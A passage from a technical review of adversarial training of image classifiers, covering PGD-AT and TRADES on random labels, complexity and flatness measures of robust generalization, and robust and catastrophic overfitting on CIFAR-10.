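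Liu and colleagues got a different result from a related measurement. They moved the weights of trained CIFAR-10 networks slightly in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two resulting points. The perturbations were nearly the same along a random direction and differed strongly only along the direction in which the loss curved most. Those networks had learned true labels, and the lengths of the moves in the two studies aren't comparable. Still, the result suggests that sudden switches of the worst-case image are not equally common everywhere, and that measurements on an untrained network mainly describe the start of training.

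### Phasing in the attack

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained on a mixture of the clean loss and the PGD-AT loss:

(1 − γ) · CE(f(x), y) + γ · max over x′ in S(x) of CE(f(x′), y)

Training on random labels converged when γ rose gradually from 0 to 1, which shifted the objective from ordinary training to pure PGD-AT.

The result fits the theorem well. The gradient of the mixture is the clean gradient plus γ times the difference between the PGD-AT gradient and the clean one. That difference is at most εK, so the largest possible jump falls from 2εK to 2γεK, which is zero at the start because γ is zero. TRADES also learned clean images before attacked ones, and the schedule follows the same order.

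TRADES differs from PGD-AT in both its loss and its label-free attack. The γ schedule keeps PGD-AT's label-based attack throughout, so memorizing random labels doesn't require the label-free attack. It is an open question whether that attack would be enough by itself. *PRBench* includes KL-PGD, which finds adversarial examples as TRADES does but trains on them as PGD-AT does. With true CIFAR-10 labels and a ResNet-18, the robust generalization gap under twenty-step PGD was 25.0 points for PGD-AT, 16.1 for TRADES and 14.6 for KL-PGD. The choice of attack can evidently change the outcome of training a good deal, and training with KL-PGD on random labels would test whether it also affects convergence.

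However, besides changing the size of the jumps, the intervention gives the network time to memorize the clean images before the attack reaches full strength. A smaller jump term also doesn't always make training succeed. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks that change only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. They proved that mixing in the clean loss reduces the jump term in their bound as well. Yet when they trained with a one-step attack on true labels, the mixture reached a robust accuracy of only 2.6%, compared with 0.0% for the plain adversarial loss and 55.4% for the TRADES version. Replacing one-hot labels with softer targets based on the network's earlier predictions gave 29.3% without any mixing. Their networks failed differently, by learning to resist only the weak attack used in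 training, so the result is a reason for caution about smoothing in general but doesn't contradict the γ experiment.

### Unstable or stuck?

Gradient instability alone doesn't explain why PGD-AT fits true labels but not random ones. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on whether the labels are true, and the term 2εK is also present when PGD-AT succeeds on true labels at 8/255.

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues studied this using training labels that were 80% noise, a setting where PGD-AT also fails. They compared the gradients on 100 correctly labelled training images with those on 100 wrongly labelled ones. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first, which helps the network learn the true classes. In PGD-AT, the gradients of the two groups were almost equal in size. They conclude that unstable gradients from the noisy examples overwhelm the useful ones. But the equal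 gradients could be a result of the failure instead of its cause, because a network that has learned nothing and gives every class about the same probability would also have similar gradients for right and wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues describe a different obstacle, in which training gets stuck near its starting point. In the first 2,000 updates of CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels, they found that with larger perturbation budgets the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and the training error fell more slowly. They also proved that a large enough budget makes all-zero weights the best solution for a linear classifier, which then gives the same answer for every input.

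One of their examples shows how this happens. It has a single weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)), so training should make θ negative. With a perturbation budget of 0.6, the gradients just below and just above θ = 0 are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so training lowers θ. With a budget of 1.2, the gradients are −0.1 and 1.1, so training pushes θ back to zero from both sides.

Conflicting labels can also keep w at zero, at a much smaller perturbation budget. Suppose the earlier example, with ε = 0.1, has a second image with x = 0.4. If both images have the label +1, the average PGD-AT gradient is −0.275 just below w = 0 and −0.175 just above it. The gradient jumps at zero but is negative on both sides, so training increases w. If the second image has the label −1 instead, the averages are −0.075 and +0.025, and w can't leave zero. The clean gradients of the two images now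 nearly cancel, and the remainder is smaller than the effect of the attack. TRADES still moves w away from zero, because the average clean gradient there is −0.025 and the penalty adds nothing to it.

This suggests how random labels and a modest attack could together stop training. True labels give many images a common direction in which to change the weights, which can outweigh the attack, but random labels give them almost no common direction. In the two-image example, no robust solution exists because the images are too close together. More generally, a linear classifier's adversarial loss is convex and so has no false minima, which means training can get stuck at zero only if no weights classify all the images robustly. A deep network's loss is not convex, so it may have a trap near the start and a robust solution far away. The TRADES run shows that the robust solution exists.

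The γ schedule fits this account as well as it fits instability, because the clean loss moves the network away from its starting point before the attack takes over. By the end of the schedule, γ is 1 and the jump term is at full strength, but the network still fits the random labels. Whatever stops PGD-AT from fitting them therefore seems to act mainly early in training. Liu and colleagues found a milder benefit on true labels when they raised the perturbation budget gradually from zero. With a ResNet-18 at 8/255, this reduced the error under ten-step PGD from 55.0% to 53.5%. Raising the learning rate gradually did not help in the same way.

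### Slow convergence

A third possibility is that PGD-AT would eventually fit the random labels but takes far too long. Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that adversarial training can behave this way in logistic regression, the linear classifier of the examples above but with many inputs. If some weights classify all the training points robustly, gradient descent converges with any constant step size, and the loss eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. But for any number of steps T above a certain minimum, there is a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive value, whatever the step size. On the same data, the loss also rises again infinitely often.

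The construction uses a single training point with one large input and a huge number of inputs smaller than the attacker's budget. An attacker can reverse the sign of each small input, so the weights on them should be zero. But a weight's gradient jumps as the weight crosses zero, as in the one-weight example, so steps of fixed size overshoot and the weights swing back and forth around zero. Each weight's swing adds little to the loss, but there are so many small inputs that together they outweigh the progress on the large one for at least T steps. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually stops rising, and large steps can speed up training.

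So training can converge even when gradients are unstable, and a run of limited length isn't enough to tell whether training will never converge or is converging very slowly. The proof covers only linear classifiers trained on the whole data set at every step.

Feng and Paudice also trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. In ordinary training, sharpness rose and then hovered around 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training, it rose and then drifted downwards while oscillating. Replacing the attack with random perturbations reproduced the ordinary pattern, so the difference comes from how the attack responds to the network, not just from the images changing at every step. However, the study held the attacked images fixed when computing sharpness, as is common. This leaves out the switch from one worst-case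 image to another, which causes the jump in Theorem 1.

### Why convergence theorems don't predict the failure

Two theorems that predate the Tsinghua experiments seem to imply that PGD-AT should fit random labels. Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network comes close to the lowest robust loss available near its starting weights. For two-layer networks, they also gave conditions under which that loss is close to zero. Yi Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, proved convergence to a low robust training loss for two-layer networks of more moderate width. Neither result requires the labels to be true. Gao and colleagues require only that the permitted regions around images with different labels don't overlap, and Yi Zhang and colleagues require that all images lie far enough apart.

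Both proofs also show that gradient instability, meaning abrupt changes in the gradient, doesn't prevent convergence in very wide networks. Such a network barely has to move its weights to fit the data, and over that short distance its output is almost a linear function of the weights. The proofs then treat training as a game in which the attack picks a new loss function at every step. For convex losses, gradient descent with small steps does almost as well on average as the best fixed choice of weights, however abruptly the loss changes.

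The experiments are far from this setting. For a network with H layers, the theorem of Gao and colleagues requires a width that grows with H¹⁶, which for 28 layers is about 10²³ before counting other factors. It also requires an extra step after each update that returns the weights to a small region around their starting values. Their two-layer result doesn't require this step, but in the case they work out in full, the width grows exponentially with the number of input values.

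Yi Zhang and colleagues avoid the exponential growth, at the price of a strong dependence on how far apart the images are. With images scaled to length 1, the smallest distance between any two of them δ and an ℓ2 budget ε, the required width is a polynomial in d and in

(n/τ)^(1/s), where s = δ(δ − 2ε)

and τ is the target loss. If δ is 1.2 and ε is 0.05, the exponent 1/s is about 0.8. If the closest pair is only 0.2 apart, it is 50. A few near-duplicates are therefore enough to make the requirement absurd, although one can leave them out and accept errors on them. The theorem also covers a regression loss instead of cross-entropy.

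Both results require step sizes that shrink with the width of the network or the target loss, and both guarantee only that the best network reached during training is good, which need not be the last one. They don't cover a 28-layer network trained with large steps that move its weights far from their starting values. The failed attempts to make PGD-AT fit random labels also leave open whether it could do so with much smaller steps, since the lowest starting learning rate that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues report trying was 0.01.

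## What random labels show about measures of model complexity

Without regularizers, a network trained with TRADES had a robust generalization gap of 62 points on true labels and 99 points on random labels. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the weights that training found.

Many researchers have tried to explain the gap between training and test accuracy with complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network. They expect a network to have less room to encode individual images if its output changes gradually with its input, or if its weights don't need precise settings. A lower complexity score should therefore go with a smaller gap.

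### Four measures

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested four such measures. Two of them use the size of the weights, where Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i:

spectral measure: (1/γ) · ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖Wₘ‖₂

ℓ1 measure: (1/γ) · (‖W₁‖₁ + ‖W₂‖₁ + … + ‖Wₘ‖₁)

The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which a matrix W can lengthen its input. The product of the layers' spectral norms therefore limits how far a change in the image can move the network's class scores, as long as the operations between layers don't amplify the change. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, a change of length 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.9. Theoretical bounds on the robust generalization gap contain this product.

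The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It suits attacks that can change each colour value by at most ε, because in a linear classifier, changing every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm.

Both measures divide by a margin γ, which reflects how far the correct class's score exceeds the others. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the spectral product without changing the predicted class, but it also doubles the margin, so the ratio stays the same.

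The other two measures describe the shape of the loss. Input curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. It gives the rate at which the slope of the loss changes in the direction where the loss bends most. Weight flatness concerns the weights instead of the image: it measures how much the adversarial loss changes when the weights move along a random direction. (The same idea underlies adversarial weight perturbation, a training method that looks for flat solutions.)

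### Three measures fail the test

Networks trained on random labels can be used to test whether a low score on a complexity measure ensures a small robust generalization gap. With various combinations of regularizers, the six TRADES networks trained on random labels had gaps of 69 to 99 points, and the six trained on true labels had gaps of 48 to 62, so every random-label network had a larger gap than every true-label one. A measure fails the test if it gives one of the random-label networks a lower score than one of the true-label networks.

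The spectral measure, the ℓ1 measure and input curvature all failed, scoring some random-label networks as simpler than true-label ones. Weight flatness was more reliable. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues conclude that existing measures don't adequately explain robust generalization.

The test is better at rejecting measures than at confirming them. It used few networks, and the two groups, trained on true labels and on random labels, differ in much more than their generalization gaps. A measure could separate the groups perfectly and still be useless for choosing between two networks trained on true labels, which is the usual task. All the random-label networks were trained with TRADES because PGD-AT didn't converge, so weight flatness might do less well with another training method.

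Comparing the random-label networks with each other adds little. They withstand the attack on less than 0.25% of test images, so each network's gap nearly equals its robust training accuracy. The network with a gap of 69 points generalized no better than the one with a gap of 99 points; its gap was smaller because it had fitted fewer of its training labels.

### Flatness and robustness on true labels

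Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested flatness on a wider range of networks with true labels. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, TRADES and many variants, and measured how much the adversarial loss rose when they changed the weights. They reran the attack after each change, because reusing perturbations computed for the old weights would underestimate the loss.

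A measure of this kind has to account for the scale of the weights. When Stutz and colleagues doubled the scale of a network's weights, its robustness stayed the same, but the largest curvature of its loss fell from 1,990 to 505. Halving the scale raised the curvature to 7,936. They therefore limited the change in each layer's weights to a fixed fraction of the weights' size. The average-case measure used random changes of up to 50%, and the worst-case measure used the most damaging change of up to 0.075%.

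Adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Within a single PGD-AT run, the solution became sharper just as robust overfitting began. Some results are below, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. A larger rise in loss means a sharper solution.

| Training | Robust test accuracy, % | Robust generalization gap, points | Average rise in loss |
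|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 37.2 | 52.1 | 1.21 |
| PGD-AT with SiLU activation | 40.0 | 54.4 | 1.71 |
| PGD-AT with label smoothing | 38.8 | 53.2 | 0.65 |
| TRADES | 43.3 | 40.9 | 0.57 |
| PGD-AT with Entropy-SGD | 41.4 | 12.5 | 0.28 |
| PGD-AT with extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 5.7 | 0.32 |

The relationship is clear but has exceptions. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat solutions, found the flattest one, but its robust test accuracy was almost 10 points lower than that of training with extra images. Label smoothing, which replaces one-hot labels with softer ones, nearly halved the rise in loss but left the gap roughly unchanged.

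Stutz and colleagues mainly report that flatness correlates with test loss, but they also plotted it against the gap between training and test loss and found that flatter solutions had smaller gaps. Their published accuracy figures for 19 training methods show the same pattern. In 142 of the 171 pairs, the network with the larger accuracy gap is also the sharper one.

### A test on 1,344 networks

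The largest study, *Fantastic Robustness Measures* by Hoki Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), contradicts this. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of eight settings, including the architecture, training method, batch size, use of extra data and early stopping. They computed each measure on the training images and compared it with the robust generalization gap under ten-step PGD.

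They used Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of network pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A good complexity measure should have a clearly positive coefficient.

| Measure | All networks | Networks with adversarial training loss up to 1.5 | Networks with similar adversarial training loss |
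|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case sharpness, clean loss | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Average-case sharpness, adversarial loss | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| Adversarial training loss | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |

The spectral product, here not divided by a margin, does as badly as it did in the random-label test. Path norm, the network's total output for an all-ones input after every weight has been squared, does better. The input gradient is consistently related to the gap, but in an unexpected direction, since networks whose loss is steeper around the training images tend to have smaller gaps. This also held for more than 100 published networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

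The adversarial loss on the training set is by far the best predictor in the first two columns. The more closely a network fits its attacked training images, the larger its gap. This is partly arithmetic, because robust training accuracy ranged up to 100% while robust test accuracy never exceeded 65%. A measure can therefore seem to predict generalization when it mostly tracks how well the network fits the training set, which is the same problem as in the random-label group. Among networks with similar training loss, every measure is a weak predictor, though the input gradient is the best of them.

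Regression results support the same point. Adversarial training loss combined with any one other measure accounted for 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap. The same kind of regression never accounted for more than 48% of the variation in robust test accuracy.

### Why the two studies disagree about flatness

Hoki Kim and colleagues used the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues, with weight changes of the same relative size, and found that sharper networks had slightly smaller gaps. The choice of networks partly explains this result. The eight settings imply that 192 of the 1,344 networks were trained without attacks. These networks withstand PGD on almost no training or test images, so their gaps are close to zero, but this does not mean that their robustness generalizes well. Leaving out networks with a high adversarial training loss changes the coefficient from −0.36 to −0.15.

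The studies agree that flatter networks tend to be more robust on test images. The large study found a correlation coefficient of −0.42 between sharpness and robust test accuracy, consistent with the results of Stutz and colleagues. The studies disagree about how sharpness relates to the gap between training and test performance. The choice of networks doesn't fully explain this disagreement, because the coefficient for the gap is still slightly negative among the better-fitted networks.

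One flatness measure did have a strong positive coefficient with the gap, 0.59. It is based on how much random noise the weights can absorb before the error on attacked training images rises noticeably. Hoki Kim and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the contrast between robust and non-robust networks, and without the poorly fitted networks the coefficient falls to 0.26. (Their formula gives sharper solutions a higher value, while their description says the opposite.)

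Weight flatness is therefore a fair indicator of robustness on new images, but it doesn't reliably predict the gap. Its success in the random-label test doesn't generally carry over to networks trained on true labels.

### Measures in ordinary training

Research on networks trained without attacks has found similar problems. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found none that worked in every setting. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile because modest changes to the training setup can change them a lot while barely affecting how well the network generalizes.

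Combining a measure of sharpness with one of complexity may help explain generalization. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a 2017 comparison of true and random labels found that sharpness was insufficient alone but worked better when combined with the size of the weights. They paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity and looked at pairs of networks in which one scored lower on both. With suitable measures, that network usually had the smaller generalization gap, although some settings remained unexplained. Sharpness worked much better when measured by moving the weights a substantial distance than when measured as the curvature at a single point. This may be one reason why the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues, which changes the weights far more, did better than their worst-case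 measure.

Cheng and colleagues also point out that penalizing a quantity during training may improve a network even if that quantity doesn't explain why some networks generalize better than others. Weight decay often helps, for example, but rescaling a network's layers can change the total size of its weights without changing its predictions. Similarly, a training method that favors flat solutions can improve robustness even if flatness doesn't explain the gap.

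### What theory says about smoothness

Random labels can also test theoretical bounds. *PRBench* gives a bound on the gap in loss that depends on the number of training images, the number of training steps, and constants for how quickly the network's outputs and gradients can change. The labels don't appear in this bound. Unless the constants differ between true and random labels, the bound must be at least as large as the random-label network's gap, so it can't explain why the gap is smaller with true labels.

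Another line of theory starts from the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 for a broad family of data distributions. Under this law, a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant than to fit the data at all. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalization.

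More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared loss. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, T the average loss on clean training inputs, and ρ the size of the attack. An attack can move the output by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√T + Lρ)². On new data no function can have a loss below σ², because the noise is unpredictable. Subtracting gives

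robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − (√T + Lρ)²

Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, so that σ² = 1, and a function fits them all exactly, so that T = 0. The gap is at least 0.75 if Lρ is 0.5, and at least 0.99 if the function is smoother and Lρ is only 0.1. The guaranteed gap grows because a smoother function fits attacked copies of the training inputs more closely, while new random labels remain unpredictable. A smooth function can generalize badly if it has fitted noise, which helps to explain why measures of smoothness alone do poorly.

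Fitting noise at many points also requires a minimum L, since the function has to change between neighbouring points with different labels. More and colleagues show that this minimum grows at least in proportion to n^(1/d) for n examples with d input values each, whatever the size of the attack. Among functions with a small robust loss, the minimum depends on the size of the attack, and for a fixed ρ it eventually stops growing with n.

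These results have little bearing on CIFAR-10. It has 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, so n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and a million times as many images would raise it only to 1.008. More and colleagues report no experiments, and their proofs don't cover cross-entropy.

### Starting from a network that memorized random labels

Complexity measures describe a trained network, but how it was trained also matters. An earlier study of ordinary training had found that a network first fitted to random labels and then trained on the true ones performs much worse than one started from random weights. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with TRADES on CIFAR-10. They trained on true labels from both starting points, once with plain stochastic gradient descent and once with data augmentation, weight decay and momentum.

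With plain gradient descent, the network that started from memorized random labels reached lower test accuracy than the other network. With the three additions, both networks reached nearly the same natural and robust test accuracy. The group added all three at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

Training from both starting points used the same architecture, true labels and TRADES loss, so the difference under plain gradient descent must come from the starting weights and the path training takes from them.

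## What robust overfitting is and what it is not

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, identified and named robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. In their main example, they trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 and fell to 48.6% by the end.

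### How large the fall is

The usual measure is the difference between the best checkpoint, saved at the peak, and the final one. Rice and colleagues took the average of the last five epochs as the final value. They reported error rates, which correspond to these accuracies, in percent:

| Data | Attack budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall, points | Change in natural accuracy |
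|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | −13.5 |
| SVHN | 128/255 (ℓ2) | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255 (ℓ2) | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 128/255 (ℓ2) | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | −2.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | −23.1 |

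The paper gives three different ℓ2 budgets for ImageNet. The ImageNet rows are less typical than the others because Rice and colleagues continued training robust networks that another group had already trained. The first network's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3% before it fell, and it still swung widely in the last epochs.

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment three times with a ResNet-18. Under ten-step PGD, average robust accuracy fell from 52.62% to 44.91% with PGD-AT and from 53.25% to 50.48% with TRADES. The runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so chance can't explain the falls. The falls were slightly smaller under AutoAttack, at 6.2 and 2.1 points. Natural accuracy rose over the same epochs, from 83.76% to 84.93% with PGD-AT and from 81.34% to 82.70% with TRADES.

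During robust overfitting, the network gets no worse at recognizing unmodified images, except on ImageNet and in one CIFAR-100 run. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* tracked the test images that withstood the attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one. The last network still classified these images correctly without the attack, but its decision boundary had moved closer to them.

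### The role of the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. In the standard recipe, it starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumps right after the first reduction and then starts to decline, which makes the reduction look like the cause of the decline.

Rice and colleagues therefore tried schedules that lower the learning rate gradually, in many small steps, linearly, or along a cosine curve. The accuracy curves were smoother but still peaked and fell, and each peak was lower than with the sudden drop. On SVHN, where training starts at a rate of 0.01, accuracy began to decline before the rate was lowered. Rice and colleagues suggest that the rate was already low enough for robust overfitting to begin.

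Robust overfitting can also occur without a low learning rate. Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, observed it with the rate held at 0.1 throughout. They used no weight decay, which may be why robust test accuracy declined without a drop in the learning rate. The learning rate therefore affects how high robust test accuracy peaks and when it starts to fall, but not whether it falls.

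Changing the optimizer doesn't eliminate robust overfitting. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a newer optimizer, in training against several kinds of attack at once. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon had reached 40–44% robust accuracy, compared with 25–35% for stochastic gradient descent. Several Muon runs still overfitted later.

### Early stopping and its rivals

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch where robust accuracy peaked. To find that epoch without using the test set, Rice and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images they had held out. For a pre-activation ResNet-18, the network chosen this way had 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that was best on the test set.

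Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress since PGD-AT. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, and its public code ended training one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, robust accuracy peaked at that epoch and fell to 49.4% by the end. PGD-AT, when stopped at its peak, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and against the same twenty-step attack.

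Rice and colleagues also tried other standard remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting. One was cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image. Another was extra data: 500,000 additional pictures, labelled by an ordinary classifier. These are the robust test accuracies, in percent:

| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
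| Weight decay | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

(For weight decay, the paper also gives a final accuracy of 48.6%.)

Weight decay, cutout and mixup leave peak robust test accuracy within half a percentage point of what early stopping achieves alone. They can reduce the decline after the peak, but early stopping already avoids that decline, so adding them brings almost no benefit. Stronger weight penalties prevented the decline, but the network performed poorly throughout training.

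Only the extra images raised the peak substantially. With them, the 7-point difference between best and final accuracy is misleading. The test curve stayed roughly flat but fluctuated over a range of almost 10 points even after training had converged, so the best checkpoint is just the epoch where accuracy happened to be highest. A difference between best and final accuracy is evidence of robust overfitting only if the curve trends downward.

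### A large gap is not robust overfitting

The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust training and test accuracy at one point in training, whereas robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy as training continues. More and colleagues treat them as separate problems. Suppose that robust training accuracy rises from 60% to 95% while robust test accuracy stays at 50%. The gap grows from 10 to 45 points, but there is no robust overfitting, and stopping early would not improve test accuracy. If test accuracy instead falls from 50% to 45%, the gap grows by 40 points, and robust overfitting accounts for only 5 of them. Eliminating robust overfitting can therefore leave most of the gap.

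Networks trained without attacks also have a gap between training and test accuracy, but their test accuracy rarely falls much late in training. Chengyu Dong and colleagues saw no such decline when they trained a WRN-28-5 on 5,000 unmodified CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 epochs. Because late declines are rare, practitioners usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can.

The terminology can make this difference easy to miss. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses "natural overfitting" for the gap itself, which was about 5 points in its ordinary training run, and "robust overfitting" for the gradual decline. The paper also notes that remedies for one kind usually do little for another.

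### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training is slow because PGD needs many steps for every image. A faster version uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that this version can work well or fail completely, depending on where the step starts and how large it is. They called the failure catastrophic overfitting. When the attack started from the clean CIFAR-10 image, the trained network had a natural accuracy of 85.18% but a robust accuracy of 0.00% against PGD. When it started from a random point within the budget, robust accuracy was 44.01%. Doubling the step size, which always pushes the image to the edge of the budget, returned robust accuracy to 0.00%.

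Here the network overfits to the weak attack. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the failure to gradient masking, in which the network learns to make its gradient at the starting image useless for finding nearby images with high loss. A single step then misses the adversarial examples, but an attack with many steps still finds them. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which this happened around epoch 13. Accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed just as accuracy against FGSM jumped on both the training and test images.

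A strong attack on the training images can distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails on those images as well as on new ones. A network with robust overfitting withstands the attack on its training images better than it did earlier in training and fails only on new ones. Catastrophic overfitting also happens suddenly, while robust overfitting develops gradually.

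The same training method can suffer from either catastrophic or robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that single-step training with a recommended step size of 10/255 overfitted catastrophically within 200 epochs. A smaller step of 7/255 prevented this, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't depend on the strength of the training attack.

### Very long training can reverse the fall

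In ordinary training, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets larger or training gets longer, a pattern called double descent. Rice and colleagues found it in adversarial training when they varied the width of the network, but wider networks still overfitted during training. Doubling the width of the WRN-28-10 raised its best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, but the wider network still lost 7 points between its best and final accuracy. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena because larger networks helped and longer training hurt.

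Chengyu Dong and colleagues trained for far longer, using PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 with the constant learning rate described above. The result depended on the size of the network:

- In a small network, robust test error fell throughout, so there was no robust overfitting.
- In a medium-sized network, it fell and then rose.
- In a WRN-28-5, it fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs.

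They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time. In ordinary training, double descent usually requires many wrong labels in the training set, which is part of why they attribute robust overfitting to the labels.

The definition still describes what happens between the peak and the end of a run, but the experimenter chooses when the run ends. The difference between best and final accuracy depends on training length and network size, so it isn't a fixed property of PGD-AT or TRADES. This also means that more training doesn't always make robustness worse, as runs of 200 epochs suggest.

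The recovery is less certain under the usual recipe, which lowers the learning rate in sudden drops. With drops at epochs 100 and 500, Chengyu Dong and colleagues saw no second descent within 1,000 epochs, though they suspect that the very small steps late in training only delay it. The second descent did appear with the cosine schedule and with a cyclic one, in which the rate rises and then falls. Even when a recovery comes, waiting for it takes much more training than stopping at the peak, which typically comes soon after epoch 100.

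### The perturbation budget

Robust overfitting also depends on the perturbation budget ε. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found none at small budgets with either PGD-AT or TRADES, and they use this as evidence that one-hot labels cause it. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) plotted training and test curves on CIFAR-10 for budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting was more severe at the larger budgets. They describe it as less pronounced at 2/255, not absent, which suggests that it increases gradually with ε rather than appearing at a sharp threshold.

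Above a budget of 8/255, the drop in robust accuracy between the best and the last checkpoint starts to shrink. Accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5% at 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255 and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255, so the drop shrank from 5.3 to 3.2 points. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a weakening of robust overfitting. However, the peak is also lower at larger budgets, and the drop as a share of the peak is nearly constant, at 11%, 12% and 10%. The evidence that robust overfitting grows with ε up to 8/255 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it weakens at larger budgets.

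### What early stopping costs

A drawback of early stopping is that no single epoch is best for both natural and robust accuracy, because natural accuracy often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* therefore advises choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images, since choosing by natural accuracy would give the wrong one.

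Stopping early lowers natural accuracy by very different amounts in different networks. Chengyu Dong and colleagues compared the best robust checkpoint with the last one for several networks trained with PGD-AT, using AutoAttack to measure robustness. With a WRN-34-10, stopping early raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points and lowered natural accuracy by only 0.2. With a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.2, from 84.91% at the end of training to 82.67% at the robust peak. With VGG-19, an older design, it raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points, from 39.12% to 42.21%, but lowered natural accuracy by 6.5, from 80.45% to 73.95%.

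## The argument that one-hot labels cause robust overfitting

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the targets that adversarial training uses. An attacked copy of a training image keeps the one-hot label of the original, so training pushes the network to be certain about it. They argue that some attacked images don't warrant certainty, and that robustness on new images falls once the network becomes certain about them anyway. The argument has five premises:

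1. For some training images, the right prediction on the worst permitted version has low confidence.
2. Standard adversarial training demands full confidence on every image.
3. The images for which this demand is unsuitable are a stable feature of the dataset, not an accident of one training run.
4. The network fits these images late in training.
5. Fitting them makes the network less robust on new images.

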